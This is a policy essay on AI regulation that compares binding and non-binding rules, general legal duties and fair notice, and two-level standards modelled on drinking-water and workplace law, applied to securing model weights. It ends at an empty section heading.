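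### Do general duties give companies enough notice?

A company can fairly object that it can't obey a law without knowing what the law requires. This was one of the main arguments over SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required shutoff switches, cybersecurity protections and safety testing before release, according to SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way*. It would also have imposed a general duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or help cause a catastrophe. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" against such a risk, but legislators softened it that August.

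Opponents said that frontier AI was too new to have settled safety practices, so a developer might not learn what counted as reasonable until a jury decided the question after a disaster. Supporters replied that developers already owed reasonable care under negligence law, whether or not the bill passed.

The supporters were largely right about existing law, but that doesn't answer the complaint about notice, since negligence law is vague too. A better answer is that the bill directed courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with other developers' plans, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, a company could match its competitors and still fail to meet its duty. Newsom's veto message was mostly about a different issue, the bill's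 focus on the largest models regardless of how people used them.

American courts have considered the notice objection in computer security cases. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment details of hundreds of thousands of customers. When the Federal Trade Commission sued, Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what security the law required. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the company was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct might fail a cost-benefit test. The court thought Wyndham clearly had that notice after the second break-in.

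However, the objection succeeded against an order that the commission issued to LabMD, a medical laboratory, requiring it to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court struck the order down because it didn't tell the company what to do, so no judge could fairly decide whether LabMD had disobeyed it.

Workplace safety law deals with the problem by requiring the regulator to be specific. Since 1970, American employers have had a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. Since *National Realty* (1973), the government has had to identify the particular steps an employer should have taken and show that they were feasible and useful. Regulators have used this duty where no specific rule applied. After a killer whale drowned a trainer at SeaWorld in 2010, they used it to require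 more protection for trainers during shows, and an appeals court upheld the requirement.

Under a similar AI law, a regulator could penalize a developer for poor security only after naming a feasible control the developer should have used. This would be fairly easy for SL3, because RAND has published a list of controls that developers could read in advance. It would be harder for SL5, because some of the protections it requires for training new models don't exist yet.

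The California suit could raise the same problem. The *LabMD* decision doesn't bind the state's courts, but a judge who orders OpenAI to test its models securely will still have to specify what secure testing requires, or nobody will be able to tell whether OpenAI has obeyed.

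## Do countries agree to stricter AI rules when the rules are not binding?

Countries may agree to stricter AI rules when the rules are not binding, because they risk less by accepting them. A California judge can order OpenAI to test its models more securely, but no international court can give that order to the United States or China unless they have accepted its authority. Governments also choose which agreements to join, so cautious ones may weaken a binding treaty or stay out of it.

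### Depth and legal force

An agreement has legal force if international law obliges the parties to keep it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure an agreement's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty can have legal force without depth, for example if every country promises only to carry on as before.

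Abbott, Keohane and colleagues divide the legal character of an agreement into three parts in *The Concept of Legalization*. Obligation is whether the parties are legally bound, precision is how exactly the text states what they must do, and delegation is whether they have given a court or other third party the power to interpret and apply the agreement. An agreement can have a lot of one and little of another.

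Two members of that group, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, used this scheme in "Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (2000) to explain why governments often prefer softer agreements. Hard law makes a promise more believable because breaking it has worse consequences. But hard law takes longer to negotiate, restricts a government's freedom, and commits it before anyone knows how expensive the rules will be. A softer agreement lets governments try out a rule and tighten it once they understand the problem better.

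The legal scholar Kal Raustiala objected to this sliding scale in "Form and Substance in International Agreements" (2005). In his view, an agreement is either a binding contract or a nonbinding pledge. Governments bargain over that choice along with depth and monitoring, and they may have to concede on one to gain on another. If some insist on a contract, others may protect themselves by demanding weaker terms or laxer monitoring. A pledge can therefore be deeper than the contract the same governments would have signed.

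Pollution in the North Sea is a good example. Binding conventions had made slow progress when, in 1987, ministers from the surrounding countries declared that they would cut the hazardous substances and nutrients reaching the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995. The declaration had no legal force. Countries missed some of the targets, notably for nitrogen from farms, but they made large cuts in many pollutants. (The declaration doesn't deserve all the credit, since a poisonous algal bloom and the deaths of thousands of seals in 1988 had alarmed the public.)

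A government that isn't sure it can meet an ambitious target has a reason to keep the promise soft or the target low. Guzman points out in *The Design of International Agreements* that firmer commitments improve compliance because a violator loses more, but they also leave the parties worse off overall when a violation happens anyway. A company that breaks a contract usually pays damages to the other side, whereas a state that breaks a treaty mostly loses its reputation for keeping promises, and nobody gains what it loses.

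### What a good compliance record can hide

In the 1990s, a group of scholars that Downs and colleagues call the managerial school argued that enforcement mattered much less than people thought. Its best-known members, Abram and Antonia Chayes, found that states generally kept their agreements even though nobody punished violations. They usually attributed violations to unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, or economic and social changes outside the state's control. They recommended helping states that fell short, settling disputes and making every state's conduct more visible.

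Downs and colleagues accepted that states usually comply with treaties, but argued that a high rate of compliance may only show that the treaties required little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done any harm. She goes to 15 concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and 15 in a district that made no cuts. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States similarly choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

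Their model of a trade agreement shows why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries each start with tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut them, but each gains even more by cheating while the other complies. The only deterrent is that the other country will raise its own tariffs again for a while. If the agreement cuts tariffs by 5 percent, two periods of punishment are enough to make cheating unprofitable. With larger cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. If the cut is more than about 37 percent, even permanent punishment can't deter cheating. The exact figures depend on assumptions such as a 5 percent interest rate.

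The history of arms control and trade partly supports the idea that countries agree to stricter rules when the rules are not binding. SALT II, the American-Soviet nuclear agreement of 1979, let the total number of weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both sides were already planning. But trade rules became much stricter over the decades as enforcement grew. Members of the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade authorized retaliation only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, approves retaliation automatically unless its members unanimously reject it.

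Downs and colleagues have more difficulty explaining the agreements at the end of the Cold War. START, for example, cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40 percent without provisions for punishing violations. They concede that deep agreements of this kind exist, but suspect that START was shallower than it looks, because the Soviet system that would have built the extra weapons was collapsing. They may be right, but nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so a defender of the theory can often say that a deep agreement was really shallow.

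They also dispute the managerial school's innocent explanations for violations. Japan systematically and often secretly violated the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships in the 1920s. Its cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced. Making violations more visible doesn't help much if nobody is willing to act on them. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew of or suspected.

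### When worse compliance brings more safety

Non-binding AI standards may be stricter than binding ones, but if strict agreements need enforcement, states will break them. This seems to count against non-binding standards, though a strict rule that many states break can still do more good than a weaker one they all follow.

Suppose ten states are negotiating an AI safety rule, and we can measure each state's extra precautions in units. If the rule requires 2 units, all ten comply. If it requires 10, only four comply, and the other six take no extra precautions.

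| | Modest rule | Demanding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Extra precaution required of each state | 2 | 10 |
| States that comply | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Total extra precaution | 10 × 2 = 20 | 4 × 10 = 40 |
| Extra precaution by the least careful state | 2 | 0 |

Only four of the ten states comply with the demanding rule, but it produces twice as much precaution in total as the less demanding one. It would still produce more if only three complied. If the six that don't comply made some effort but fell short, as countries did with nitrogen in the North Sea, the total would be higher still.

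However, adding up precautions makes sense only if each state's efforts reduce the danger regardless of what the others do. This is roughly true of accidents in separate laboratories, but other dangers depend on the least careful participant. In "From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot" (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each resident builds the sea wall on their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest section, so extra height elsewhere is wasted.

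If all ten states have equally capable models, model theft resembles the island case, because a demanding rule that only four states follow leaves thieves six easy targets. But if those four have much better models than the rest, the rule protects the models most worth stealing. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so a strict rule that only those two countries followed could achieve more than a lax rule that every country followed.

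A drafter therefore has to know how many countries will comply, which ones they are, and whether the danger depends on what all countries do combined or on the country that does the least.

### Four international texts on AI

Governments have negotiated several international texts on AI since 2019, but only one of the best known is legally binding. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. In 2023, the G7 group of large industrial democracies issued a code of conduct for companies through its Hiroshima Process. The binding text is the 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights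 organization separate from the European Union.

| Text | What it requires or recommends on safety | Exemptions | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Principles | AI systems should be robust, secure and safe, and people should be able to override, repair or shut down a harmful one | None stated | The OECD tracks national policies |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Governments should assess the ethical impact of AI and should not use it for social scoring or mass surveillance | None stated | Governments report periodically on themselves |
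| G7 code | Developers of the most advanced AI should test for dangerous abilities, report limitations and secure their systems | Covers only the most advanced systems | Companies can publish answers to an OECD questionnaire |
| Council of Europe convention | Governments must assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National defense, national security and most research before release; flexible rules for companies | A conference of the parties reviews governments' reports, and each country must have its own oversight body |

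The binding convention has weaker provisions on protecting model weights than the voluntary G7 code. The G7 code calls on developers to invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, and says these controls "may include" securing model weights. The convention doesn't mention weights. It obliges governments to take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliable AI, which could include security requirements, so a government could ratify it and still leave every developer at SL1, the lowest security level.

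The convention is also less strict about surveillance than UNESCO's text, which says that AI systems should not be used for mass surveillance. The convention only requires a government to consider whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses that it judges incompatible with human rights, so a government that decides against a ban has still complied.

But the convention requires more after harm has occurred. Governments must make sure that people whose human rights an AI system has seriously affected can get enough information to challenge what happened, complain to a competent authority and obtain an effective remedy. The G7 code has no duties this firm, and mostly covers what companies do before harm occurs.

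The comparison fits Raustiala's theory fairly well, but four texts with different purposes can't prove it. A human rights organization would probably have said little about the theft of model weights even in a non-binding declaration. The negotiations over the convention are better evidence. The United States and some of its allies wanted a treaty that would cover mainly governments, while others wanted it to apply equally to companies. The compromise lets each government either apply the convention's main duties to companies or address the risks from companies by other appropriate means. The governments that wanted a binding agreement had to accept weaker terms to keep the others in.

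The convention's legal force is also limited. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, it is high on obligation but low on precision and delegation. No international court can hear a complaint that a government has broken it, although national courts may use it where domestic law allows. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. But it enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, and that had not happened by the end of 2025.

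The other texts have wider support. The OECD principles have 47 adherents, including the European Union, and all 193 countries that belonged to UNESCO in 2021 approved its recommendation. The United States was not a member then. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. The OECD launched the questionnaire for the G7 code in February 2025, and about 20 organizations published answers in the first round. Companies describe their own practices in their answers, which nobody audits.

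It is less clear that the non-binding texts are deep in Downs's sense. Much of the G7 code repeats what the largest American developers had promised the White House three months earlier, so it required little new from them. UNESCO's position on mass surveillance would require enormous changes in some countries, but governments that practice mass surveillance also approved it, and none has faced noticeable consequences. The non-binding texts contain stricter wording, but there is much less evidence that they have changed what governments do.

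The EU's AI Act binds developers and requires more of them than any of these four texts does. The Act doesn't refute the theory, because EU members had already given common institutions the power to make laws and impose fines. Downs and colleagues saw the same pattern in the 1990s, when European governments strengthened their Court of Justice as they deepened their cooperation.

### The United Nations and the US-China dialogue

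The United Nations has chosen to start with discussion. In August 2025, its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarize AI research every year without prescribing policy. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither can impose rules on developers or states, so governments have almost no obligations they could violate.

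The panel could still make later rules easier to agree on by giving governments shared evidence. Governments that disagree about how dangerous a model is will also disagree about how much security it needs. But even if they all accepted the evidence, they would have an incentive to cheat on an expensive rule.

The United States and China have made a smaller but possibly more useful arrangement. Axios reported that after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US announced on September 25, 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The governments planned another exchange by November. They have not announced any limits on training, security level for model weights, or inspections.

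A channel for governments to explain AI incidents to each other doesn't need much enforcement. If an American developer's AI agents broke into a Chinese network during a test that went wrong, neither government would want the break-in mistaken for a deliberate attack, so both would gain from a quick and truthful explanation. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow had a similar purpose, and neither side had much to gain by cutting it off.

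A promise not to steal each other's model weights would be very different, because each side would gain by secretly breaking it. Under the trade model, such a promise would probably need a large penalty to hold, and even that might not be enough because theft is so hard to detect. But each country can protect its own weights without the other's consent, so it can require developers to guard against foreign spies without waiting for an agreement.

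### Do weaker rules win wider adoption?

In *Minimal Sufficiency and AI Governance*, published in Communications of the ACM, computer scientist Micah Beck argues that a voluntary standard should be as weak as it can be while still achieving its necessary goals. He reasons that each extra requirement reduces the number of settings in which people can adopt the standard, and that people can abandon a voluntary standard more easily than a regulation. His main examples are the Unix operating system and the basic protocols of the internet, which spread almost everywhere partly because they required so little of the systems that used them.

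The argument is a good warning against adding nonessential requirements to a safety standard. For instance, more countries might agree to a rule on the theft of model weights if it didn't also require labels on AI-generated images. Faveri and colleagues cite a collection of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and warn that companies are already unsure which ones to follow.

But a rule also has to be sufficient to meet its goal, and Beck's principle doesn't say what the goal should be. He acknowledges that people may disagree about what is necessary and what is only desirable. If the goal is to stop theft by the most capable states, even the weakest sufficient rule is extremely demanding. A weaker rule, such as "Developers should take security seriously", would win wider support, but it isn't sufficient because a developer could follow it and remain an easy target. Wide adoption of such a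 rule would not improve security, and it might lead the public to believe that somebody has dealt with the problem.

The internet is also an easy case because a company that adopts the standard protocols can connect to everyone else who uses them, while one that deviates mostly hurts itself. A company that pays to secure its model weights gains much less from doing so. Making a safety rule cheaper to follow removes one reason to reject it but doesn't create the kind of reward that spread the internet's protocols.

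Beck's principle works best for the parts of AI safety where everyone gains from doing the same thing. Countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how to describe a model's abilities or whom to call in an emergency. Such rules can be widely adopted and useful even if they are weak.

### Do non-binding texts become law?

A non-binding text might be worth having even if few governments follow it now, because legislators may later turn it into law. This has already happened on a small scale in AI. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both use very similar wording. California now also requires large developers to have safety frameworks, which companies had promised in Seoul.

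Neither case shows that a demanding promise will survive being made into binding law. Governments give up little by adopting a shared definition, and lawmakers had good reason to want companies to face the same one everywhere. California let each company set its own level of safety.

Outside AI, some older non-binding rules led to binding law. The OECD's 1980 guidelines on privacy were not binding, but Australia based much of its Privacy Act of 1988 on them. In 1989, two UN agencies began a voluntary scheme that let countries refuse imports of certain dangerous chemicals and pesticides, and exporting countries were supposed to respect their decisions. Governments turned the scheme into a binding treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, in 1998. It came into force in 2004, after they had spent years learning how the procedure worked.

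These successes are easy to find because people remember them. Governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro also agreed on principles for protecting forests, and many hoped a global treaty would follow, but more than 30 years later there is none. Counting only the texts that became law would repeat the school board member's mistake of ignoring how hard the task was and how many other texts never became law.

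Even the voluntary rules that became binding took years to do so. The privacy guidelines took eight years to reach Australian law, and the chemicals scheme took 15 years to become a treaty in force. At that pace, a 2026 pledge to secure model weights would become binding between 2034 and 2041, but the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to protect their most capable models at SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

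## Should the ideal and the enforceable rule be written as two separate standards?

A legislature that wants developers to reach SL5 but can inspect only for SL3 could publish SL5 as a goal and SL3 as the law. American drinking water law already works this way.

### Two numbers for drinking water

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes two numbers for most of the drinking-water contaminants it regulates. The first is an unenforceable health goal, the highest level at which EPA expects no harm to anyone, with a margin of safety. EPA sets this goal without considering what treatment plants can remove or laboratories can detect, so it acknowledges that water systems sometimes cannot meet it. The second is a legal limit, which EPA must set as close to the goal as is feasible with the best available technology, taking cost into account.

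EPA's goal for arsenic in drinking water is zero, and its limit is 10 parts per billion. Hydroviv's *Why Does EPA Allow “Acceptable Amounts” of Toxic Chemicals In Drinking Water?*, a post by a company that sells water filters, attributes the difference to the expense of removing arsenic completely. But when EPA lowered the limit from 50 in 2001, it found that 3 parts per billion was feasible and decided that the benefits of going below 10 did not justify the cost, so expense explains only the gap between 3 and 10. The rest of the gap is due to the limits of technology. If EPA had published only the limit, people could have mistaken 10 for a safe level.

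In 2024 EPA set a goal of zero and a limit of 4 parts per trillion for PFOA, a long-lasting industrial chemical linked to cancer. Water systems must meet the limit by April 2029. EPA's *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels* (2026) proposes giving eligible systems two more years if they ask, without changing either number. The extension was still a proposal in October, according to EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026). A federal appeals court heard a challenge to the 2024 rule from utilities and industry groups on September 18, according to Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. National Law Review's *D.C. Court Hears Arguments on PFAS Drinking Water Limits* (2026) says the PFOA limit will probably survive.

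Community water systems must send customers an annual report that lists the amount of each regulated contaminant they detected beside the goal and the limit. EPA must review its limits every six years, and any revision has to maintain or increase protection. That safeguard is incomplete, because EPA is now trying to withdraw its 2024 limits on several related chemicals. EPA says it broke the required procedure when it adopted them.

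### Where other laws put the cost

The Clean Air Act uses one standard, under which EPA must limit common air pollutants to the level that public health requires. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that the act "unambiguously bars cost considerations" when the agency sets that level (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Upholds EPA Standard-Setting Under the Clean Air Act*). States can consider compliance costs later, when they decide which polluters must cut their emissions and how.

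This rule mattered in 2025, when EPA, under President Trump, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the agency's own limit on fine particles. EPA had lowered the limit from 12 micrograms per cubic meter to 9 in 2024, and it now argued that it should have considered the cost to businesses. In June 2026 the court unanimously found that EPA's arguments "lack merit", AP (2026) reported.

Scientists have found no level of fine particles that is clearly harmless, so a limit based strictly on health might have to be close to zero. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote separately in *Whitman* that the Clean Air Act doesn't require EPA to eliminate all risk. The agency therefore has to judge how much risk is acceptable, but it can't defend its choice by pointing to the cost of a stricter limit. Some critics also think the approach is too expensive. Resources' *Clean Air: Is the Sky the Limit?* questions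 how disproportionate a burden society is willing to bear for it. Drinking water law lets officials be more candid, because they can set a goal of zero and then explain why the enforceable limit is higher.

American workplace law builds feasibility into the limit itself. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must protect workers from serious damage to their health "to the extent feasible". In the 1970s it set limits on cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis. Textile companies objected that OSHA had not shown that the benefits justified the costs. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had already decided how to weigh the two by requiring as much protection as was feasible.

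OSHA limited cotton dust in yarn making to 200 micrograms per cubic meter. The industry had proposed 500, which would have left about a quarter of workers with at least early signs of byssinosis, the lung disease the dust causes. A union had proposed 100, but OSHA decided that the mills lacked the technology to meet it. The agency knew that some workers would still get sick at 200, but someone who read only the limit could have mistaken the level the mills could achieve for a safe one.

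| Law | Ideal | Enforceable limit | Where cost or feasibility comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drinking water | Published separately, ignoring feasibility | As close to the ideal as feasible | In setting the limit |
| US outdoor air | No separate number | What public health requires | In how states meet the limit |
| US workplaces | No separate number in the rule | The most protective feasible level | In setting the limit |

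Building feasibility into a legal limit also gives companies more grounds to challenge it in court. In 1989, OSHA tried to set or tighten limits for several hundred substances at once. An appeals court struck them all down in 1992, partly because the agency hadn't shown that each one was feasible. More recently, a court rejected EPA's near-ban on the solvent methylene chloride. According to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* (2026), one of several reasons was that EPA had not properly examined feasible alternatives. Drinking water limits can also be challenged as infeasible, but a ruling against the limit gives no reason to change the health goal.

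### Did the WHO's guideline tighten European law?

One body can publish the ideal while another writes the law. In 2005 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that annual average levels of fine particles stay below 10 micrograms per cubic meter. In 2008 the European Union (EU) adopted a legal limit of 25, to apply from 2015. The WHO lowered its guideline to 5 in 2021, and in 2024 the EU adopted a new limit of 10, to apply from 2030.

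The WHO guideline probably helped tighten the EU limits. The European Commission had promised in 2021 to bring them closer to the WHO's recommendations, and in 2023 the European Parliament voted for a limit of 5 by 2035. Both used the guideline as a target, and the Parliament could bargain from its position when national governments wanted weaker rules. The new law also requires regular reviews that take the WHO's guidelines into account.

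But Europe's air had become cleaner in the meantime, which made a limit of 10 cheaper to meet, and the medical research behind the guideline might have persuaded legislators on its own. The delay was also long. EU law will not reach the level the WHO recommended in 2005 until 2030, and the WHO has since halved its guideline.

American workplace law shows how long a legislature or agency can ignore an ideal. In 1974 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a government research body, recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic meter for silica dust, which scars the lungs. OSHA, the agency that sets enforceable limits, adopted that limit 42 years later, in 2016. OSHA says that many of its limits are outdated, and it publishes stricter recommendations from other bodies beside them, but it is not required to close the gap by any particular date.

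### Duty and aspiration

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller distinguished two kinds of morality. The morality of duty contains the basic rules people need to live together, and those who break them are condemned. The morality of aspiration concerns excellence, and someone who falls short of it has missed an opportunity but hasn't necessarily done wrong. Borrowing from Adam Smith, Fuller compared duties to the rules of grammar, which can be exact, and aspirations to advice on writing elegantly, which is always loose.

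In *The Morality of Law*, Lon Fuller imagined a scale that runs from the most obvious duties up to the highest human achievements, with a pointer marking where duty ends. If lawmakers set the pointer too high, they stifle experiment. If they set it too low, people may start treating real duties as optional.

Fuller also explained why a law should not demand the impossible. A good teacher may ask for more than her students can do and then congratulate them on how far they got, but a judge can't do that. When people break a law they could not have obeyed, officials must either punish them unjustly or ignore the violation, and if officials keep ignoring violations, people lose respect for the law.

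This argument helps decide which parts of SL5 belong in a binding statute. A developer that suspects a contractor of working for a foreign intelligence service can investigate, so the statute can require it to, even if no inspector would notice a failure. Nobody can yet train new models at full SL5, so a statute that required this immediately would put officials in the position Fuller described. Legislators could publish that requirement as a goal and turn it into law once the technology exists.

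Fuller's distinction fits AI safety imperfectly, because protection against catastrophe is a basic need, not a form of excellence like good prose. The people who would die after a theft need SL5 whether or not a developer can provide it. The goal of zero arsenic similarly describes a basic need, water that won't make people sick.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen's distinction between principles of justice and "rules of regulation", from *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), fits better. People choose rules of regulation, such as tax codes, for their effects, so they have to consider how people behave and what officials can check. They do not choose principles of justice for their effects. These principles express what people believe justice is, and people use them, along with other values, to decide which rules to adopt.

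Cohen argued that if a principle depends on a fact, some deeper principle explains why that fact matters. For example, someone might say that developers should protect their weights at SL5 because hostile states try to steal them. If asked why the thefts matter, they might answer that nobody should expose others to catastrophe without a very good reason. That principle would still be true if no state had ever stolen a model. On Cohen's view, a shortage of inspectors is a reason to choose a different rule of regulation but doesn't change the principle.

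The philosopher Andrew Williams objected in "Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity" (1998) that principles of justice have to be public, meaning that people can tell whether they and others are following them. On this view, a demand that nobody can check is not a demand of justice. Cohen replied that justice can require things that are very hard to check, such as not letting racial prejudice affect one's choices. His reply is convincing, since a biased employer wrongs an applicant even if nobody can prove it. But Williams's condition is a good one for regulations, because companies won't trust a rule if they can't tell whether their competitors are following it.

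### The morality of war and the law of war

The strongest argument for making law differ from morality may come from the philosophy of war. International law gives soldiers on both sides the same right to kill enemy soldiers, even if one side is fighting a war of conquest. Jeff McMahan thinks they don't have the same moral right. He argues that people who defend their country against an unjust invasion have done nothing to lose their right to life, so an invading soldier who kills them wrongs them, even if he obeys every law of war.

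In "The Morality of War and the Law of War" (2008), McMahan nevertheless argues that the law should keep treating both sides equally, at least for now. Nearly all soldiers believe their side is in the right, and no impartial court can settle the matter during the fighting. If the law denied protection to unjust soldiers, each army would deny it to the other. Soldiers who expected punishment merely for fighting would also have less reason to surrender. A law that matched morality would therefore cause more wrongful deaths.

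Henry Shue replied in "Do We Need a 'Morality of War'?", published in the same volume. He thinks McMahan's moral rules come from ordinary life, where people can find out who has done what and treat each person accordingly, but soldiers in battle can't do that. In Shue's view, the morally best rules for war are the ones that limit its harm under the conditions soldiers face. He thinks morality in war requires following these rules, so he sees no need for a separate set of moral rules.

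A follower of Shue could argue that if SL3 is the best rule anyone can apply, it is what developers owe the public, and a separate ideal standard is unnecessary. This argument is weaker for AI than for war, Shue's subject. Soldiers usually can't know whether the person they are shooting at deserves it, but a developer can learn a great deal about its own security and what its model can do. If it learns that SL3 will not stop a likely thief, which the general rule couldn't take into account, it can improve its security or not build the model.

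McMahan's argument also gives a reason not to publish some ideals. A principle such as "the responsible developer may continue while reckless ones must stop" would fail for the same reason as a law that protected only soldiers on the just side, since every developer thinks it is the responsible one. SL5 avoids this problem because it sets the same requirements for any developer with a model that needs it.

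### Rules for the public and rules for officials

Meir Dan-Cohen distinguished two kinds of legal rules in "Decision Rules and Conduct Rules" (1984), developing an idea from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Conduct rules tell the public what to do, and decision rules tell officials what to do when someone breaks a conduct rule. Dan-Cohen imagined the public and officials in separate soundproof rooms, so that each group hears only the rules addressed to it.

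In that world, the public would hear that nobody may commit a crime, even under threat, while judges would hear that they should excuse people who gave in to threats that an ordinary person couldn't have resisted. People would then resist as hard as they could, and judges could still be merciful. In the real world, people learn about the excuse, and some may give in too soon. Dan-Cohen thought the two groups are still partly separated, because most people know few details of criminal law.

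An AI statute could use the same division. Its conduct rule might require developers to protect their weights against any attacker they should expect, while its decision rule might allow fines only for failing to install a listed SL3 control. Companies would then get the fair warning they are entitled to before punishment.

But frontier developers have lawyers who will read both rules and can tell the company exactly how little it has to do to avoid a fine. A lenient decision rule will therefore weaken the conduct rule more than it would for ordinary citizens. Keeping the decision rule secret would be unfair and probably wouldn't work for long. So anyone who publishes a demanding standard with a lenient penalty needs another way to push companies to aim for the standard.

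### What an ideal needs if it is to do any work

A published ideal is more likely to influence companies and legislators if it has a measurable target. "Keep the risk of catastrophe very low" is a sound principle, but two people could disagree indefinitely about whether a company meets it. The EPA, by contrast, uses a formula to calculate its health goals for many chemicals. Suppose studies suggest that people can safely take in 0.001 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight each day. A person who weighs 80 kilograms can then take in 0.08 milligrams a day. If a fifth of her exposure comes from the two liters of water she drinks each day, that water can contain 0.016 milligrams in total, so the goal is 0.008 milligrams per liter.

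AI standards don't have to aim for zero risk. The law professor Yoo (2026) argues in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* that they should state acceptable levels of risk and compare them with real alternatives. He points out that a company that spent its whole budget on security would have no product and still wouldn't be perfectly secure. He quotes Australia's Productivity Commission, which would judge a self-driving car against a competent human driver rather than a world without road deaths.

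The comparison works well for cars because people already drive. For a catastrophe that only a new model makes possible, the realistic alternative may be that nobody builds the model yet, and the acceptable added risk could be very small. Yoo's method is still useful because a drafter who follows it has to state how much risk the model adds and which alternative it is being compared with.

Security levels give drafters a more definite target, although nobody can directly observe whether a system would stop every attacker at its level. EPA has a similar problem with contaminants that it can't practically measure, so it requires a treatment method instead of setting a maximum level. A security goal could likewise name the attacker and list the protections that experts think would stop it.

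A company also has to report how far it is from the goal. Publishing a measurement of PFOA in a reservoir doesn't add to the contamination, but publishing that a developer has reached only SL2 might help a thief choose a target. A government could publish a figure for the whole industry, such as "two of six developers have reached SL4", and give each company's results only to regulators and that company's board. This would put less pressure on individual companies than a water report puts on a utility, but legislators would still know how much remained to be done.

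The ideal and the legal limit should both be reviewed on a set date. EPA's six-year interval would be much too long for AI, since ChatGPT did not exist six years ago. An annual review could compare what the law requires with what developers can achieve. If the government decided not to raise the limit, it would have to publish its reasons, including whether the obstacle was technology or cost.

Somebody other than the regulated company should write the ideal. A company that sets its own goal can lower it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's two-column table comes close to a two-level standard, but Anthropic writes both columns. The draft SL5 standard has a target date and more independent authors, although they include security engineers from frontier developers. It lacks a public report on how far each developer is from meeting it.

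Government agencies can also reverse their positions. In *U.S. court rejects EPA bid to ease regulations for coal-fired power plants*, Shepardson and Volcovici quote the appeals court's remark that EPA had at first defended its fine-particle limit. A separate scientific body could keep publishing the goal after an election. It would need independent funding and members with no financial interest in the result, which will be hard to arrange in a field where so many experts work for developers.

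### Usefulness and the chance of adoption

People who propose AI rules often have to trade usefulness against feasibility, the chance that a company or legislature will accept the rule. A ban on large training runs without strong evidence of safety, with quarterly checks by outside auditors, would be very useful, but companies would fight it. They would much more readily accept a duty to audit themselves and report anything they judged dangerous, but that would reduce risk less.

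Suppose a strict rule would lower the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points but has a 10% chance of becoming law, while a mild rule would lower it by 1 point and has an 80% chance. The expected reduction is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points for the strict rule and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points for the mild one. A drafter who can propose only one should choose the mild rule.

Now suppose the drafter proposes the mild rule as law and publishes the strict one as an ideal. Suppose also that, if the mild rule passes, the ideal creates a 10% chance that legislators later adopt the strict rule, which would add another 4 points to the reduction. The expected reduction becomes 0.8 × (1 + 0.1 × 4) = 1.12 points. These figures are invented, and they leave out any harm that might happen during the wait for the strict rule.

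Companies might instead fight the mild rule harder if they saw the ideal as a plan for the next law. If that cut the mild rule's chance of passing from 80% to 50%, the expected reduction would be 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 points, less than from proposing the mild rule alone. Passing the mild rule might also use up political attention and convince legislators that they had solved the problem, so the strict rule never followed.

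The tradeoff is smaller for some measures than for others. Companies have their own reasons to prevent theft of their model weights, so better security can be both useful and fairly easy to adopt, at least until it significantly slows their work. Public opinion can also change quickly after an accident. After the summer's break-ins, for example, California's governor revived some ideas from SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. Legislators can draw on a detailed ideal standard when opinion changes this way.

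### Cheap talk, low ceilings and confusion

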